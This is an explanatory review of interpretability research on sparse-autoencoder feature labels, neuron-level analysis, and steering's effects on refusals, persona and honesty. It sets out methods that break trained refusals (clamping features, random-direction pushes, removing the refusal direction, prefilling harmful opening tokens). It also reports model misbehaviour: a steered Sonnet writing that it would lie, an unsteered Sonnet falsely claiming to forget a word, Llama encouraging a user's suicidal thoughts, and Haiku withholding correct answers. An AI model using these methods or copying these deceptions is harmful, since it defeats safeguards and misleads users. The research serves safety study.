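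Other features did not match their labels. One in layer 29, labelled "references to coffee", was active on the letters "coff", including in "coffin". Given the start of a sentence about a funeral at which five people lowered something, the ordinary model continued with a coffin, while the model with this feature turned down used words such as "casket". A feature labelled as about Morocco responded to "mor", including in "morsel" and "morals". Another, labelled as about exposure to hazards or influential experiences, was also active on a photographer's exposure settings, and turning it down removed the word "exposure" there too.

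In these cases, the feature's effect on the output matched what activated it, but the label was wrong. Someone who tested the feature on enough varied texts could have corrected the label. Someone who trusted the label and turned down the "coffee" feature would have changed sentences about funerals without knowing why.

Labels also did not reliably distinguish similar features. Layer 18 had five features related to coffee, with labels that separated, for example, café culture from coffee's cultural significance. Ronge and colleagues chose ten words or phrases to suit each label and measured how active all five features were on every list. The intended feature was the most active on only two of the five lists. One feature, labelled "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee", was inactive on the word "coffee" alone but active after "cup of" or "drank", even when the drink was poison.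 Across all layers, more than 150 labels mentioned coffee. Three features had the same label, "references to coffee", but were active on different words and had different effects when steered.

Some features were active on almost all text. One feature in the layer 15 autoencoder was labelled as being about climate change but was active on more than 96% of tokens. It is easy to miss this when writing a label only from a feature's strongest examples.

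Some steering results also differed from what the features' labels would suggest. The one tennis feature in layer 16 changed the model's favourite sport from baseball to soccer at a strength of 1, and to tennis only at 2. A feature for the health effects of coffee made the model name coffee at strength 5, but hot tea first at 6 and 8. A feature for pigeons and "airborne topics" made the model give the American robin as its example of a bird at strengths of 2, 5 and 10.

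Ronge and colleagues presented these as examples and did not estimate how common such failures are. They argued that a method meant for safety-critical use should not have faults this easy to find. Most of the steering evidence consists of single continuations of 70 tokens, and slight steering can switch a model from one sport to another by chance, so the step through soccer may be weak evidence about the tennis feature. The dictionaries were also far smaller than Sonnet's. Larger ones might contain fewer features for fragments such as "coff" but would probably contain more near-duplicates.

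### Readable features and effective ones

In *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured the gap more systematically. They trained 90 autoencoders on three small open models, using five designs and six levels of sparsity. They scored each autoencoder's interpretability by testing how well a language model, given descriptions of the autoencoder's features, could predict which texts activate them. They scored steering with the AxBench benchmark.

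They compared the two rankings using Kendall's coefficient, which is 1 if the rankings agree on every pair of autoencoders, −1 if they disagree on every pair and 0 if there is no relation. The result was 0.298, which means that in roughly 65% of pairs, the autoencoder with more readable features was also better for steering. The relation was clearest for the sparsest autoencoders, with about 50 active features per token, and disappeared for those with several hundred.

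Wang and colleagues then chose features by how much raising each one changed the model's confidence in its most likely next tokens. This improved steering scores by about 53% on average over the best earlier selection method, which also looked at a feature's effect on the output. Among the features chosen this way, how interpretable a feature was no longer had much, if any, relation to how well it steered. Readable descriptions may therefore help people avoid the worst features but be of little use for finding the best.

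A label that fits a feature at one strength may also not fit it at another. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single steering vector that makes a model perform a different task at each of four strengths, one of which is writing with negative sentiment. In a second experiment, two vectors each steered towards their own task, but their sum steered towards an unrelated third. Neither result should be possible if a vector's direction always stood for one concept and its length for the intensity of that concept.

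Hewitt found these vectors by optimisation. This proves that such directions exist in common models, but not that features from an autoencoder behave this way. Hewitt anticipated this objection and argued that there is no good reason to regard autoencoder directions, or differences between averages, as more natural than these. Whether or not that is right, the experiments are a reason to test a feature at the strength someone intends to use.

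### Would neurons be easier to read?

Researchers turned to autoencoders because single neurons seemed to mix unrelated concepts. In late 2026, several of them argued that the field had given up on neurons too early. These neurons are in the MLP blocks, which process each token separately in every layer. An MLP neuron computes a number *a*, multiplies it by a fixed vector *w*, and adds the result to the residual stream. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) therefore describes a neuron as a steering vector whose strength depends on the context. A researcher can steer with a neuron by adding *w* at a chosen strength, without first training an autoencoder.

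The broadest case comes from Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools. In October, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread the classic examples of superposition, including some that Cammarata had helped to publish. On this account, a neuron that seems to have unrelated jobs usually began with one and expanded from it. For example, a neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, counted the positive and negative sides of each neuron separately. About 90% of these sides had one main job, around 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. These shares depend on how many weak activations one counts and what one considers a single job, and Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis.

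*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, November 2026) tested a related model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Setting the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations to zero raised the model's loss by only 2.9%, so the model relies mostly on a small share of its neurons for any token. AI agents ran experiments on each neuron and wrote a description of it. The descriptions made it possible to tell text that activates a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. When the researchers switched a neuron off and substituted activations predicted from its description, they reversed 73% of the repairable damage. This goes further than most tests of labels, because it uses the description in place of the neuron inside the working model. The 95% figure is less impressive, since telling a relevant passage from a random one is much easier than telling apart five coffee features. Tigges and colleagues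 acknowledge that some neurons do mix concepts.

Shone (Anthropic Fellows Program) and Dunlap (Anthropic) tested neurons as tools for steering models and detecting harmful text. They picked neurons in open models based on both what activates them and what they add to the output. These neurons steered behaviour about as well as methods that need training. They detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity searches, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. For steering, the main advantage of neurons is therefore that they need neither a dictionary nor labelled data.

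Their companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, reports that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. It also gives an example of the labelling problem. One neuron in Llama 3.1 adds "John" to the output both when the model is asked about the author of the fourth Gospel and when the subject is John the Ripper, a program for cracking passwords. An automated description of when the neuron is active doesn't mention John, and the neuron seems to respond to unrelated subjects if you look only at its inputs.

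Defenders of autoencoders can reply that the two methods are applied to different parts of the model. Linsefors expects models to squeeze extra features into the residual stream, where there is much more need for compression, but not into MLP neurons (*I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, 2026). If so, Goodfire could be right about neurons while researchers still need something like an autoencoder to separate the contents of the residual stream, where Templeton and colleagues trained theirs. However, Linsefors does not advocate the older view and considers superposition a concept of limited practical use.

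Earlier direct comparisons also favoured features. When Templeton and colleagues inspected 50 random neurons and 50 random features in Sonnet by hand, the neurons were much harder to interpret and typically responded to several unrelated contexts. Advocates of neurons reply that tools and models have improved since then. The new descriptions are based on far more experiments per neuron than the old ones, so a fair comparison would test autoencoder features just as thoroughly.

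Explaining a model's answer neuron by neuron is also more work in larger models. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) repeated Goodfire's test of switching off weak neurons on 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the number of neurons that a model had to keep per token rose about twentyfold from the smallest model to the largest, even though the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) pointed out that it is also unknown whether the findings hold for the unpublished designs of leading companies, but expected at least some of them to carry over.

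Autoencoders are still used for safety work. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that it had used groups of their features when assessing Claude Opus 4.6, and that it was testing a version that averages activations over a whole turn of a conversation. In the same report, it complained that many features are "boring" because they track syntax or particular words instead of anything relevant to safety. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* in December that the company's interpretability team had moved away from its long-term aim of breaking models down completely into interpretable parts. Someone who only wants to steer a model needs a direction with a known effect, not a complete breakdown of the model. The John neuron shows that the effect still has to be checked when steering with neurons instead of features.

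### Steering by a label

If a feature has a good label, we can expect texts that strongly activate it to be mostly about the named concept, in the model and layer where researchers found it. That makes the feature a sensible first candidate for steering, but raising it won't necessarily produce more of the concept, because a label usually names a topic and leaves out what the model does with it. Ronge and colleagues cite an earlier warning from Anthropic that features with labels about discrimination affect discriminatory output, but don't necessarily raise or lower it predictably. Templeton and colleagues similarly noted that knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different things. Raising a feature labelled "deception" might make a model write about liars, suspect the user of lying, or lie.

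Turning down a labelled feature may not remove the concept either. The model may have other features for it, just as it has five for coffee in a single layer, and the autoencoder may have missed some of what the model represents.

Ronge and colleagues compare testing a feature to testing a drug. Regulators require evidence of a drug's benefits and side effects across varied groups of patients, but not a full account of how it acts on every pathway in the body. For a feature, this means raising and lowering it at the intended strength, both on many prompts like those the model will receive and on unrelated ones where nothing should change. Nobody can do this for millions of features, so researchers first need a quicker way to choose which ones to test. Templeton and colleagues found that a quick estimate of a feature's contribution to the output predicted the effect of removing it far better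 than its activation strength did.

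## Can switching on a feature override a trained refusal?

The best-known test of whether steering can override a trained refusal used one request and one feature. Templeton and colleagues asked Claude 3 Sonnet to write an email asking someone to send the user money. The ordinary model declined, saying that such an email would be unethical, and potentially illegal without a legitimate reason, and that asking for money through deception is fraud. The researchers then clamped a feature for scam emails to ten times its maximum and repeated the request. Sonnet wrote an email with the subject line "Urgent Request for Funds" that mentioned unforeseen circumstances, asked the recipient to transfer $1,000,000 to the sender's bank account, and promised to repay it with interest.

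The request and the weights were the same both times, so the steering caused the difference. Anthropic wrote in its announcement that activating the feature strongly enough "overcomes Claude's harmlessness training".

The announcement calls this a request for a scam email, but the request as worded in the paper doesn't mention a scam. People have honest reasons to ask for money, such as needing a loan from a relative, and many users would have found Sonnet's refusal overcautious. The experiment therefore shows steering overriding a refusal of a borderline request, which is probably easier than overriding a refusal to help with an obvious crime. The email was also crude, with blanks for both names and no believable reason for needing a million dollars.

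The example doesn't show how the refusal failed. The feature may have weakened whatever normally makes Sonnet decline, or it may have made the opening words of a scam email so probable that Sonnet never started to refuse. The clamp also applied to the user's words, so Sonnet may have processed the request itself differently.

### Other features in the same study

Templeton and colleagues reported similar examples with other safety-related features, two of which concerned software. When they set a feature for security vulnerabilities to five times its maximum, Sonnet wrote a short program that copied text into a block of memory one byte too small. Attackers can sometimes use this mistake, called a buffer overflow, to take control of a program. The code also never released the memory it had reserved. The ordinary model made neither mistake.

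The second software feature was active on discussions of backdoors, which are hidden ways into a computer system, and on pictures of hidden cameras. Clamping it made Sonnet write a backdoor that opened a network port and sent the user's input there. The code included helpful comments and variable names such as "socket_backdoor". A programmer trying to sabotage a system would be unlikely to label the backdoor, so Sonnet looks more like it was writing about backdoors than trying to deceive its user.

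The secrecy example comes closer to deception. Templeton and colleagues gave Sonnet a scratchpad, where a model writes out its reasoning before answering. When they set a feature for secrecy and discretion to five times its maximum, Sonnet wrote in the scratchpad that it would lie to the user and keep a secret. Setting a feature for sycophantic praise to five times its maximum had a milder effect on honesty. When a user claimed to have invented the saying "Stop and smell the roses", the ordinary model replied that it was an old idiom, while the steered model called the user an unmatched genius.

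The researchers went furthest with a feature for hatred and slurs, which they clamped to 20 times its maximum activation. Sonnet alternated between racist abuse and attacks on itself for writing it, once calling itself "a deplorable bot" that should be eliminated from the internet. Templeton and colleagues found the response unnerving, partly because the self-criticism suggested "an internal conflict of sorts".

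The trained rule against hate speech may still have influenced the output, even under such strong steering. Alternatively, the feature itself might explain the self-criticism. Ordinary text that contains slurs often contains angry replies to them, so a feature related to hatred could promote both. The published example doesn't show which explanation is right.

In the last example, the researchers turned a feature down instead of up. The feature was active on dialogue and mentions of assistants, and they suspected it helps Sonnet represent its own role. When asked who it was, the unmodified model said it was an AI created by Anthropic. With the feature set to minus two times its maximum, it answered, "I am a person who is here to help you."

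Most of these cases don't involve a refusal. Nobody asked Sonnet for insecure code, and a question about its identity is harmless. Steering overrode other behaviours that developers try to train into models, such as writing sound code and being honest about being an AI. The scam email is the clearest case in which the ordinary model refused a request and the steered model carried it out.

### Forced and spontaneous rule-breaking

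These experiments show what researchers can force a model to do by changing its activations, not what it would do in a conversation where nobody interferes. Templeton and colleagues wrote that the hateful output did not mean the model would say racist things when operating normally, and compared the experiment to "forcing the model to do something it's been trained to strongly resist". Anthropic similarly wrote that the sycophantic praise feature showed only that Claude could be sycophantic, not that it would be.

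The examples are limited evidence even of what steering can force. The researchers picked features that looked relevant to safety, tried different strengths and published individual responses. They did not report how many requests they tried, how often the scam feature overcame a refusal, or how often it produced nonsense instead. One success proves that an override is possible, but it can't show how reliable the method is.

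The clamped values were also far outside the features' normal range. But several related features active together in ordinary text might have a similar effect, so the values alone don't show whether a normal conversation could push Sonnet equally far in the same direction.

Templeton and colleagues considered it more important to learn when such features become active than to know that they exist. Learning this requires observing the features without changing them. For example, they wanted to know which features are active during jailbreaks and which must be active before Claude gives advice on producing weapons of mass destruction. The features' existence did not surprise them, because models are trained on a wide range of text that includes many stories about betrayal and flattery, and they did not think it should change anyone's view of how dangerous models are.

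The same study found that Sonnet was sometimes untruthful without steering. When a user asked it to forget a word, it reliably claimed to have done so. A language model can't do this, because the word remains in its input. A feature for internal conflicts and dilemmas was active just before the false answer. This lie is much smaller than the one in the secrecy experiment, but it is better evidence of how Sonnet normally behaves, because it took only an ordinary request to produce.

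### Losing the assistant persona with and without steering

A later paper, *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026), studied both forced and spontaneous changes to the assistant persona in three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B). The researchers had each model play up to 275 characters, including consultants, hermits and ghosts, and averaged its activations for each character and for when it answered as itself. They then subtracted the average of the characters from the average of the ordinary answers to get a direction they call the Assistant Axis. A model's position along this axis shows how close it is to its usual persona.

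For the steering test, Lu and colleagues chose 50 roles, such as lawyer and researcher, that the models normally played while still calling themselves an AI. They gave four different instructions for each role and asked questions such as "Who are you?" Steering slightly away from the assistant end made the models more likely to take on the role completely and stop calling themselves an AI. Stronger steering often made them speak in a mystical, theatrical style. The balance between the two effects varied by model. The result supports what the single Sonnet example suggested about identity, although they used a contrastive vector instead of an autoencoder feature.

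They then measured the models' positions along the axis during conversations without steering. Programming tasks and practical questions kept the models near the assistant end. Conversations with emotionally vulnerable users, or with users who pressed a model to reflect on its own workings, moved the models away from it. In one conversation with a simulated user in distress, Llama 3.3 70B drifted away from its assistant persona and eventually encouraged the user's thoughts of suicide.

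The Sonnet experiments contain no comparable evidence. In the Llama conversation, the model moved, without being steered, along the same direction that changes its identity under steering, and it broke a more important rule than how it describes itself. Lu and colleagues concluded that training moves models towards the assistant persona but "only loosely tethers them to it". The user in that conversation was another language model, so the example doesn't show how often such failures happen with real people.

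The persona doesn't seem to depend on a single feature, although the Sonnet example might suggest that it does. In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) used a dataset of 42,500 samples to search for features that distinguish Gemma-3-4B's normal answers from its answers when it plays a character or tells a story. They steered each candidate feature up and down on 12 prompts, which gave 72 answers per feature, and kept only features with a consistent effect.

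Fifteen of the remaining features (eight in an early layer, five in a middle layer and two in a later one) brought out assistant-like behaviour in different ways. Raising one early feature made the model describe what playing the character would feel like instead of playing it. Raising another kept the model in character but made it repeatedly ask whether it could help. Turning down one assistant feature in Sonnet may therefore have removed only part of the assistant persona, which would fit Sonnet's answer that it was a person "here to help you".

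Danilov and colleagues also identified features for a state they call Immersive Simulation Mode, in which the model is absorbed in a character or a story. When a user expressed strong emotions, the models sometimes entered this state without steering or role-play instructions, and their answers became bizarre and theatrical. Gemma did so immediately, while Llama 3.1 8B changed over several turns. Steering had produced similar theatrical behaviour in the larger models that Lu and colleagues tested, so at least this behaviour can occur both with and without steering.

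### Random directions and unrelated features

Lu and colleagues also found that steering along the axis changed the success rate of jailbreaks that give the model a new persona. *The Rogue Scalpel* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2025) measured how often steering makes open models carry out harmful requests without a jailbreak in the prompt. The models came from several families, including Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Falcon 3. The paper used JailbreakBench, a public set of 100 harmful requests in ten categories, such as fraud, malware and physical harm. It reported the share of these requests that received a harmful answer, known as the attack success rate, which it calls the compliance rate.

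*The Rogue Scalpel* first steered models with random directions, which don't stand for any concept, such as crime or refusal. According to the abstract published by ICLR, a machine learning conference, the attack success rate rose from 0% without steering to between 1% and 13% with random directions, depending on the model. An earlier version of the paper gave a higher range of 2% to 27%.

The researchers then tested 1,000 features from an autoencoder that Goodfire had trained on Llama 3.1 8B. Of these, 817 led the model to give a harmful answer to at least one of the 100 requests, and 353 did so for at least five. The most effective features had harmless labels, such as brand identity and auxiliary verbs that express possibility.

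Korznikov and colleagues also tried the brand identity feature on Llama 3.1 8B through a public steering service. When asked for a phishing email, a message that tricks people into revealing their passwords, the steered model first noted that the text was hypothetical and only for educational purposes, then wrote a false warning about a Netflix account. In other cases, it presented a harmful answer as fiction. The answers were still harmful, but these disclaimers and fictional framings suggest that part of the trained caution remained, as it may have in Sonnet's self-criticism.

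A language model judged the answers and was told to count incoherent or repetitive text as safe. This matters because steering often damages a model's writing, and a broken answer shouldn't count as help with a crime. When the researchers checked 100 answers that the judge had marked as harmful, they disagreed with it on six. The figure of 817 may be slightly too high, because one misjudged answer is enough for a feature to be counted. Such errors affect the figure of 353 less. The researchers did not check answers that the judge had marked as safe, so we don't know how many harmful ones it missed.

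Most refusals still held. Switching on the most effective feature produced harmful answers to 35 of the 100 requests, and 183 features produced none. The models were open, with at most 70 billion parameters, and the test of features covered just one model and one layer. The results therefore don't show how often steering would override refusals in Claude or other companies' leading models. The pushes were also large relative to the models' activations, so the findings don't mean that every slight adjustment is dangerous.

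Other researchers have found similar problems with steering vectors built for useful purposes, including Li and colleagues and the team behind *Steering Externalities* (2026).

### Does it matter which feature?

The results for random directions weaken the Sonnet experiment's evidence that a feature for scam emails has a special effect on the refusal to write one. If almost any large push sometimes breaks a refusal, a single success with the scam feature could be due more to the size of the push than to its direction.

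Trying several features makes it more likely that one will break a refusal by chance. Suppose a random push breaks a particular refusal 5% of the time, which is within the range Korznikov and colleagues measured. A researcher who tries ten unrelated features has about a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of seeing at least one succeed, if the attempts are independent. If only the successful attempt is published, readers may think the feature worked because of the concept in its label. Nobody has published the rate at which random pushes break refusals in Sonnet, and Templeton and colleagues did not report steering it with random directions of the same size on the same request.

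There is little evidence that features break refusals more effectively than random directions in the same model. In Llama 3.1 8B, 387 of 1,000 random directions produced harmful answers to at least five requests, compared with 353 features. The two tests steered different layers, so this small gap is weak evidence that either is more effective. When both were tested on a single request under the same conditions, the attack success rate was 2 to 4 percentage points higher for features, according to the first version of the paper. The conference abstract describes their harmful potential only as comparable.

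The label still predicted what Sonnet wrote. The request did not mention fraud, but the answer had the urgency and the implausible promise of repayment that are typical of a scam. Switching on the backdoor feature led to a backdoor, and switching on the praise feature led to praise. Random pushes would be very unlikely to produce such a close match between labels and content repeatedly.

In the comparison with contrastive vectors, only the features produced the intended behaviour for secrecy and sycophancy. This also suggests that, for these two behaviours, the effect of steering depended on the direction of the change to Sonnet's activations as well as its size. Neither test involved refusing a harmful request.

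Steering a feature can change what an answer says and whether the model refuses. The content depends heavily on the feature, but many unrelated directions can change whether the model refuses. To write the scam email, Sonnet had to stop refusing and produce something that resembled a scam. The feature's label explains the resemblance well, but it may not explain why Sonnet stopped refusing.

A stronger test would steer the same model with the scam feature, unrelated features and random directions, using pushes of the same size, on many requests for help with fraud and other crimes. If the scam feature specifically weakens the rule against fraud, it should break more fraud refusals than the other directions do, without having the same advantage on requests about other crimes, such as malware. If every direction increased compliance equally for every crime, that would suggest that steering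 damages refusals in general.

Korznikov and colleagues checked whether a feature that produced a harmful answer in one category also worked on a random request from another. It usually did little better than the average feature. Features that worked on the categories where refusals were hardest to break were only slightly more likely to work on easier ones. This is evidence against the idea that each of these features switches off refusals in general. A company also can't identify the risky features by testing them on a few harmful requests, because a feature that fails on those may succeed on others.

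Korznikov and colleagues also compared the 30 features that had produced the most harmful answers with the refusal direction, which separates cases where a model refuses from cases where it complies. The average cosine similarity was only 0.027, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle, so the features didn't seem to work by pointing along the refusal direction. The researchers suspect that the features interfere with refusals in a more complicated way, through later computations that don't simply add up directions.

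## What gives way when a refusal fails, and can the model resist?

The leading account of why refusals fail centers on the refusal direction, although the features that most often broke refusals in Llama 3.1 8B did not point along it. On this account, refusal training adds an internal signal that makes a model decline, but leaves the abilities from pretraining in place. Li and colleagues describe a model's unsafe abilities as "merely suppressed, not erased". Anything that weakens the signal, or keeps later layers from responding to it, exposes those abilities. This would explain why so many unrelated pushes can break a refusal, since each one only has to disturb the signal. If the account is right, researchers should be able to find both the signal and the intact abilities it suppresses.

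### One direction or several

The best-known evidence that refusal depends on an internal signal comes from Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters and found that refusal depends largely on one direction in the models' activations. Removing it made the models stop refusing harmful requests, and adding more of it made them refuse even harmless ones.

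Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) replied in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* that several directions are involved. In models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, they found cones of directions that control refusal. A two-dimensional cone of this kind contains two directions at right angles and every direction between them. All the models they tested had cones with up to five dimensions, and larger Qwen models seemed to have room for more dimensions than smaller ones.

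Directions at right angles can still depend on each other, because later layers mix them. When Wollschläger and colleagues removed one refusal direction, another at right angles to it also became weaker in later layers. They then used a stricter test that counts two directions as independent only if removing either one leaves the other as strong as before in every layer. Several directions passed, although each additional one had less effect on refusals. The researchers optimised all of them towards the same example answers, so they may have missed mechanisms that differ more, and they could not rule out further directions elsewhere.

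Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) found a way to reconcile the two positions in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*. They computed a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of requests involving crime or hate speech, incomplete questions, tasks the model cannot do, and harmless requests refused by mistake. The cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were almost at right angles.

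Adding any of the 11 directions nevertheless had almost the same effect. As the model refused more harmful requests, it also refused more harmless ones. The choice of direction mainly changed the style of the refusal, which could be a statement of policy, a request for missing information or a polite deflection. This may be because many of the refusal features found with an autoencoder were active across categories, while a long tail of others was specific to particular styles. Refusal doesn't depend only on what the categories share, however. When the researchers removed the direction for safety refusals, the models still declined roughly 30–50% of the requests that were incomplete or beyond their abilities.

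Models have a refusal signal that for many purposes acts as a single direction, but it has more than one component. This helps explain how the features Korznikov and colleagues tested could break refusals while barely overlapping with the single refusal direction. It also means that a safeguard that monitors only one direction could miss a failure involving another.

Recognising harm also seems to be separate from refusing. *Minionese* (2026), a study of model safety across languages, describes work by Zhao and colleagues (2025), who found one direction for harmfulness at the end of the user's instruction and another for refusal at the formatting tokens just after it. Some jailbreaks suppressed the refusal while the model still represented the request as harmful.

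### A right answer the model withholds

A preliminary study that Anthropic published in November 2025 traces a refusal signal through Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers wrote 129 two-option multiple-choice questions and paired each with a statement that the user meant to use the answer for harm. Haiku got all the questions right without these statements and 48.1% right with them. It missed the rest by picking the wrong option rather than declining to answer. The researchers call this effect harm pressure.

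Haiku scored about 50%, which is what guessing would give. A model that reliably withheld the right answer would score close to zero.

The explanation involves attention heads, the parts of a layer that copy information from earlier tokens. A head computes a vector called a query from the current token and a vector called a key from each earlier token. The dot product of the two is the attention score, and the head copies more from tokens with higher scores. Queries and keys both depend on features, so the score for an earlier token s is approximately a sum over pairs of features:

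score(s) = the sum over all pairs (i, j) of qᵢ × kⱼ(s) × Mᵢⱼ

Here qᵢ is the strength of feature i at the current token, kⱼ(s) is the strength of feature j at token s, and Mᵢⱼ is a number fixed by the head's weights. A pair of features increases the head's attention to token s if Mᵢⱼ is positive and reduces it if Mᵢⱼ is negative. When Haiku answers an ordinary multiple-choice question, a query feature for needing an answer and a key feature for correct answers form a strongly positive pair, so certain heads attend to the right option and carry its letter to the current token.

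The researchers tested three explanations for what goes wrong under harm pressure:

1. The harmful statement might change which option the model represents as correct. It mostly did not. The correct-answer feature was weaker than usual, but in about 93% of cases it was still more active on the right option than on the wrong one.
2. The heads might still select the right option, and a later step might swap it for the other. This was wrong too, because the heads themselves often attended more to the wrong option.
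3. Features for refusal might interfere with the heads. The evidence supported this explanation.

The researchers named one feature "refuse and redirect" because, in ordinary conversations, it is active when the assistant detects harm in a request and offers something else instead. When this feature was in the query and harm-detecting features were in the key, their interaction was strongly negative, at 3.4 standard deviations below the average for 1,000 random pairs of features. Its interaction with the correct-answer feature was negligible. The refusal feature therefore lowers attention to whatever the model represents as harmful, which puts the right answer at a disadvantage.

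Some invented numbers show how this could work. Suppose the correct-answer pair adds 3 to the score of the right option and nothing to the wrong one, while the harm pair subtracts 4 from the right option, which would be more useful to a criminal, and 0.5 from the wrong one. The right option then scores −1 and the wrong one −0.5, so the head attends more to the wrong option. Without the refusal feature, both subtractions disappear, the scores become 3 and 0, and the head attends more to the right option.

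Suppressing this feature in Haiku restored accuracy to 93%. The researchers got the same result when they suppressed it only in the queries of some heads in the middle layers, which is good evidence that the feature acts through attention. When they instead left the refusal feature alone and raised a harm-detecting feature on the wrong option, so that both options would look harmful, accuracy recovered to 81%.

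Lowering the harm-detecting feature on the right option should also have worked, but did not do so consistently. The researchers suggest that the model may assess harm with many features across many layers, so suppressing one is not enough. Their dictionary also missed part of the activations, and this part interacted with the refusal feature in ways they could not yet explain.

These results closely fit the leading account. Haiku's base model, which had only been pretrained, scored 100% even with the harmful statements. Later training made the model withhold its knowledge without removing it, and suppressing one feature made that knowledge available again. It is still unclear whether the later training built this mechanism or repurposed an existing one.

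The study covers only one model and single-letter answers, but some evidence suggests the mechanism is more general. The same refusal feature interacted negatively with a feature for lists of medical symptoms, which the model typically answers by telling the user to see a doctor. The researchers saw a similar pattern when a user asked for a fake invoice and the model offered a template for a legitimate one.

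### The first few words

In the harm-pressure study, the refusal feature acts before Haiku has written anything. The shallow alignment hypothesis is about what happens once a model starts writing. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argued that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of an answer. An answer that begins as a refusal will continue as one, but if it begins any other way, little stops the model from continuing.

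The researchers tested the idea on 330 harmful requests. Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of cases, and a Gemma chat model opened with "I am unable" in 96.7%. The researchers then made the base versions of Llama 2 and Gemma, which had no safety training, begin their answers with "I apologize, but I cannot". The share of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma. A base model already continues a refusal as a refusal, because such texts usually go on that way, so training can make a model look safe by changing little more than its opening words.

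To see whether safety training had taken this shortcut, Qi and colleagues compared each chat model with its base model, token by token, on a set of harmful answers. They measured the gap with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D(p‖q) = the sum over all possible next tokens w of p(w) × log(p(w)/q(w))

Here p and q are the probabilities that the chat model and the base model give to each possible next token. The divergence is zero if the two models make identical predictions, and grows as their predictions differ more. It was much higher at the first few tokens than at later ones. After several words of a harmful answer, the chat models predicted the next word much as the base models did.

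This is a weakness because the probability of a whole answer is the probability of its first token times the probability of the rest, given that first token. In an extreme case, training could lower the first factor to 0 for a harmful answer and leave the second at 1. The answer would then have a probability of 0 and the model would seem perfectly safe, but after any intervention that got the first token into the answer, the model would produce the rest. When the researchers supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, Llama-2-7B-Chat completed it harmfully in 42.1% of cases. When they supplied 40 tokens, it did so in 57.0%.

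Qi and colleagues trace the problem to the training data. People who write example answers have no reason to start helping with a crime and then refuse halfway through. When a model learns from feedback on its own answers, it soon starts nearly all its answers to harmful requests with a refusal, so it gets almost no practice at refusing after it has begun to comply.

If refusals are this shallow, steering only has to make a refusal less likely at the start of an answer, not overcome the model's caution throughout. *Steering Externalities* reports that steering for harmless purposes changed the models' predictions most at the first few tokens, where refusals became less likely. Harm pressure is also compatible with the hypothesis. A signal computed from the request would decide how the answer begins, and the beginning would decide the rest. But the Haiku study can't test whether the beginning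 decides the rest, because a one-letter answer has no later tokens.

Some evidence suggests that safety training is not entirely shallow. Sonnet reproached itself after writing abuse under the hate feature, although the feature itself might explain the self-reproach. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) provides stronger evidence. It tested whether models still recognise harm deep into an answer by inserting the formatting tokens that normally open the assistant's turn. At these tokens, a simple linear classifier could tell harmful answers from harmless ones, and the difference became clearer as the answer got longer. The ordinary words of the answer gave a much weaker signal. The model seems to keep recognising the harm after the opening but not act on it, which matches the separation between recognising harm and refusing. The method uses this recognition to restore the refusal partway through an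 answer.

### Correcting course under steering

A model could also resist by noticing that an answer has gone wrong and starting again. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, looked for this in five models from the Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families. They gave each model 38 everyday requests for explanations and steered it with a randomly chosen autoencoder feature unrelated to the request. For each feature, they set the steering strength so that first attempts averaged 30 out of 100 for relevance.

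In one case, researchers asked Llama-3.3-70B how to calculate probability while raising a feature for body positions. The model began with standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and explained probability. The first attempt scored 0 and the second 75, although the second still contained a stray reference to Snell's law, which describes how light bends.

This was rare. Llama-3.3-70B started again in 7.4% of 4,877 steered answers, and its last attempt was better than its first in about half of these, for a success rate of 3.8%. The four smaller models were all below 1%. Without steering, none of the models restarted in 7,892 trials, so steering clearly caused the restarts. The study can't show whether the largest model did better because of its size, design or training.

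The restarts don't require any internal sense of being steered, because reading the off-topic text is enough to trigger one. McKenzie and colleagues gave the off-topic openings that steering had produced to the same model without steering. In a matched comparison, the unsteered model restarted in 7–13.5% of cases, compared with 2–3% for the steered model. About 95% of the unsteered model's corrections were improvements, compared with about 50% of the steered model's. Continued steering therefore makes both the restart and the recovery less likely.

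The model's behavior after a restart is harder to explain. The researchers took 447 cases of successful correction and compared how well the steered model stayed on topic from different starting points. The continuation scored 8.7 with no text before it and 30.4 after an on-topic passage of the same length as the corrected text. The text the model wrote after correcting itself scored 54.5. Recent on-topic words therefore account for roughly half of the improvement. The other half could come from the wording of the correction, which may be an especially strong cue, or from internal processes that counteract the steering.

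There is some evidence that internal processes contribute to self-correction. The researchers identified 26 features whose activity differed between answers that matched the question and those that did not. Holding all 26 at zero lowered the rate of successful self-correction from 3.8% to 2.8%, while zeroing random features did not lower it. However, most of the self-correction remained, and the researchers did not regard the 26 features as a clear monitoring mechanism because they were a mixed group.

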